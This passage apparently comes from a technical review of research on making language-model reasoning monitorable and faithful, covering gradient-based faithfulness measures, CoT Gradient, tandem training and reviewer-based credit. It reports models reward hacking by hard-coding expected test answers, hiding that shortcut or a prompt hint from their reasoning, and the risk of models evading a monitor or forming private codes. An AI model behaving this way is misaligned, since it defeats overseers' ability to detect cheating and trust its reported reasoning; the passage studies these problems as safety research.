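Another drawback is that the reasoning gets longer. On GPQA-Diamond, reasoning from the uncompressed GPT-OSS-120B grew from 71 sentences to as many as 115. To test whether the text had more influence on the answer, the researchers resampled continuations and measured the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly changed the chance of reaching the final answer. That share rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. They found no meaningful rise in controllability after adjusting for length.

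An entropy mask could help this method by preserving variety within a group of outputs, which the reward depends on and ordinary training tends to remove. But applying the mask to the mutual-information update would exclude details that the model writes confidently, and a monitor may need those details. A developer could avoid this by masking only the update from the correctness reward and letting the mutual-information reward train every reasoning token. Attention weights would mostly emphasise the same text as the reward, because both favour text that the answer depends on. Both could therefore favour an early announcement of the answer.

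*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains models more directly for monitorability, using tests that insert hints or other influences into the prompt. It compares supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with a monitor's judgement in the reward, and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The paper's two monitorability scores generally rose, but the gains varied with the method and monitor, and the scores sometimes supported different conclusions on the same task. This approach can target disclosure of an influence, which mutual information doesn't, but including a monitor's judgement in the reward also gives the model a specific monitor to evade.

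### Measuring the route from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask whether information reaches the answer through the chain of thought or directly from the prompt. For a prompt $P$, chain of thought $C$ and answer $A$, they set three conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** The chain of thought leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so $H(A\mid C)$ is low. A separate reference model estimates this.
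- **Completeness.** Once the chain of thought is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so $I(P;A\mid C)$ is close to zero.
- **Necessity.** Changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

Testing necessity by intervention is too expensive during training, so they use gradients as a substitute. Let $g_t$ be the size of the derivative of the answer's loss with respect to the embedding of token $t$. It estimates how much a small change in that token would affect the answer. They then compare the totals for the prompt and the reasoning:

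$$\text{Grad-DE}=\frac{\sum_{t\in P}g_t}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec}=\frac{\sum_{t\in C}g_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

If the prompt's gradients add up to 3, the reasoning's to 6 and the answer's to 1, Grad-DE is 0.3 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. A lower Grad-DE and a higher Grad-Nec suggest that the answer depends more on the reasoning. Both metrics add up gradients over tokens, so response length can distort them. If the reasoning doubled in length with the same average gradient, Grad-Nec would rise to 0.75 even though no token had become more important.

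To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The sufficiency and gradient measures ranked Qwen3-8B higher, as expected, but a measure that compared the answer's probabilities with and without the reasoning ranked it lower. Agreement on one pair of models is weak support, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

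### Training answers to use the reasoning

Jia and colleagues do not reward these measures, which avoids the direct pressure that damaged probes in the experiments described earlier. They keep GRPO's samples, rewards and advantages and change only the update:

- **Update mask** stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt when the program computes the update.
- **Gradient mask** leaves that attention in place but blocks the gradient through it.
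- **CoT Gradient** lets the parameters learn only from the computation at reasoning positions.
- **FACT** disturbs the internal representation of the prompt in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

CoT Gradient resembles a token mask, but a mask deletes a token's term from the objective, while CoT Gradient keeps the answer's term and sends its gradient back through attention to the reasoning positions. This trains the model to compute something at those positions that the answer can use.

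The researchers first tested the methods on arithmetic with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. Every prompt included a hint, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. All four interventions made the model mention hints much more often, and CoT Gradient also gave much higher accuracy when the hint was wrong. The researchers then changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the reasoning. The ordinary model's answers came to respond more to changes in the prompt than to changes in the reasoning, while the answers of models trained with CoT Gradient or either attention method responded about equally to both or more to changes in the reasoning.

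In the second task, models had to repair faulty code and were rewarded for passing visible tests. Models with 4 and 12 billion parameters learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected answers. The 4B model's code passed nearly all visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. None of the interventions stopped the cheating, but CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made it appear in the reasoning much more often than ordinary GRPO or the gradient mask, which left it almost entirely hidden.

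Jia and colleagues mainly tested for disclosure by checking whether the reasoning contained the lookup table. Results were similar when a language model judged whether the reasoning revealed the shortcut. In the published example, the reasoning introduces the table as "a corrected version", without identifying it as a trick, though a monitor that can read code would still catch it. Jia and colleagues report how often the reasoning revealed shortcuts but not a monitor's false alarms, so the results cannot be converted to g-mean².

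The strongest evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, trained on ordinary mathematics problems without hints and then tested on 1,000 problems with wrong hints added. CoT Gradient matched ordinary GRPO in accuracy without hints, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. Among responses that followed the hint, the share that explicitly acknowledged it declined during training with ordinary GRPO but stayed stable with CoT Gradient. Implicit mentions rose to about 90%. In the arithmetic task, an implicit mention meant only that the hint's value appeared in the reasoning. When a model follows a hint, that value is also its answer, so writing the answer before the end of the reasoning would count as an implicit mention.

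The same loophole affects all three conditions. Suppose a hint leads the model to end its reasoning with "so the answer is 7" and then copy the 7 into its answer. The reasoning determines the answer, the prompt adds no further information about it, and changing the last line of the reasoning changes the answer. The reasoning meets all three conditions without mentioning the hint, because they test only whether the answer depends on the reasoning, not whether the reasoning explains how the model reached its conclusion.

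An entropy mask could weaken CoT Gradient. The model is usually almost certain of its answer once it has finished reasoning, so the mask would drop many answer tokens, along with the gradient that CoT Gradient sends from them back into the reasoning. Exempting the answer from the mask would avoid this. Weights based on attention flow suit CoT Gradient better, because they give extra credit to reasoning tokens that attention connects to the answer. But Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability often fell as answers attended more to the reasoning, so a stronger connection does not prove that the reasoning is easier to monitor.

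### Letting a weaker model continue the reasoning

Tandem training tests whether another model can use a model's reasoning. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which the model being trained, the senior, writes each response together with a frozen and usually weaker model, the junior. One of the two is chosen at random to write each new word. The reward depends on the final answer, so the senior does better when it writes text that the junior can continue without making a mistake that leads to a wrong answer.

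The senior was a Llama-2 model trained to put its school arithmetic in double angle brackets, and the junior was a general Llama-2 model that didn't use this notation. Within 20 updates, the share of the senior's answers with the brackets fell from 99% to 0%, while reinforcement learning without the junior left it at 99%. When the junior wrote in another language, the senior switched to that language.

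Accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, compared with 24% for the junior. The simple learning algorithm seems to be the main cause, since it also lowered accuracy from 40% to 34% without a junior. West and colleagues largely avoided the loss by also learning from failed responses and by giving less weight to the junior's tokens, which is a form of token weighting based on which model wrote the token.

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the idea to GRPO and competition mathematics. Both models began as the same Qwen3-4B model, and the update used only the senior's tokens. The table averages four benchmarks. For the scores with the junior, the two models took turns writing steps of the solution:

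| Training | Pass@4 alone (%) | Pass@4 with the junior (%) | Share retained (%) | Junior's average surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 55.56 | 52.40 | 94.3 | 0.129 |
| GRPO, same step as tandem | 53.14 | 50.60 | 95.2 | 0.114 |
| GRPO with a strong penalty for leaving the junior | 50.15 | 49.15 | 98.0 | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.85 | 54.74 | 99.8 | 0.118 |

The loss in accuracy was 0.7 points when the senior worked alone, well within the standard errors of about 2 points. Training to the chosen checkpoint took 9.4 hours instead of 7.8. The senior's overall token frequencies also stayed closer to the junior's, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence 37% lower than for GRPO.

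Part of that 37% may come from shorter training. The tandem checkpoint is from step 120 and the GRPO checkpoint is from step 200, and models tend to drift further as they train. At step 120, GRPO's reasoning was slightly easier for the junior to predict than the tandem model's. The advantage in shared problem-solving is more convincing, because it also holds when the two models are compared at the same step, and the strong penalty did not reproduce it without a larger loss of accuracy.

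Jiao and colleagues caution that a successful handoff doesn't prove that the junior model understood the reasoning, since it may have corrected an error or solved part of the problem independently. Nor does its ability to continue the text show that people can read it easily, especially when both models share an origin. The model trained with GRPO overused headings and bold labels, which some readers might prefer to the connecting phrases that the tandem model tended to use.

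A handoff can also succeed when the text omits the reason for a decision. In the ticket example, the senior might write "But Ana pays full price here" without checking the date, and the junior could correctly continue with "She pays $40". If a prompt contains a hint, both models can follow it without mentioning it. Freezing the junior makes it harder for the two to develop a new private code, since the junior cannot learn one. West and colleagues recommend additional safeguards if both models are in training.

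Tandem training should work with an entropy mask on the senior's tokens. The tandem model kept more uncertainty about its own text than the GRPO model (average surprisal of 0.088 nats versus 0.064), so the mask would still have uncertain tokens to select. Weighting by attention is more complicated, because the junior writes about half of the later text. Computing FAI from the senior's attention would measure how the senior reads that text. Using the junior's attention instead would favour the parts of the senior's reasoning that a weaker model draws on, which is closer to the purpose of tandem training.

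### Credit from a reviewer

*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, an online proposal, would have a separate language model decide which reasoning steps deserve credit. It remains untested, and its author describes it as "at the theoretical stage with planned experiments". The procedure would be:

1. The model solves a problem, and an automatic check sets the reward.
2. A reviewer model, which sees the chain of thought but not the internal activations, divides it into steps and judges which ones contributed to the solution.
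3. Tokens in useful steps receive the reward, and all other tokens receive none.

Several reviewers could judge each response, and the model would train only on the steps where they agree. Another method would use the reviewers' analysis to rewrite the chain of thought, then train the model on the edited text.

The author argues that this would favour faithful reasoning without rewarding it directly. If the text reflects how the model solved the problem, reviewers can credit the right steps and the model learns faster. If it doesn't, the credit is noisy. The author also argues that the model couldn't increase its reward by fooling the reviewers, because they decide only how to distribute the reward, not its size.

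The second argument leaves out how weights act on individual choices. Suppose a successful response with an advantage of 1.73 is equally likely to contain a sentence that looks like a careful check or a plain continuation, and both lead to equally good results. If the reviewer gives the check a weight of 1 and the continuation a weight of 0, then by the earlier formula for two options, the update raises the check's score by $0.25\eta\times1.73$, or about $0.43\eta$. The model learns to write steps that look useful even though the total reward is fixed.

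The first argument depends on reviewers recognising which steps mattered. In experiments by Du and colleagues, language models did this poorly. Even one trained for the task fell well short on correct solutions, which are the ones that would earn the reward here. A reviewer could therefore credit a tidy explanation that the model wrote after it had already settled on its answer.

The proposal would partly conflict with an entropy mask. A reviewer who judged a calculation useful would credit all of it, including the digits the model predicts with high confidence, which the mask leaves out. Multiplying the two weights would train only the uncertain tokens within useful steps. Reviewers' choices might match attention weights more often on definitions and intermediate results, but reviewers would have little reason to single out the punctuation that FlowTracer weights heavily. A small first experiment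 would compare reviewers' choices with the effects of resampling each step, before using those choices for training.
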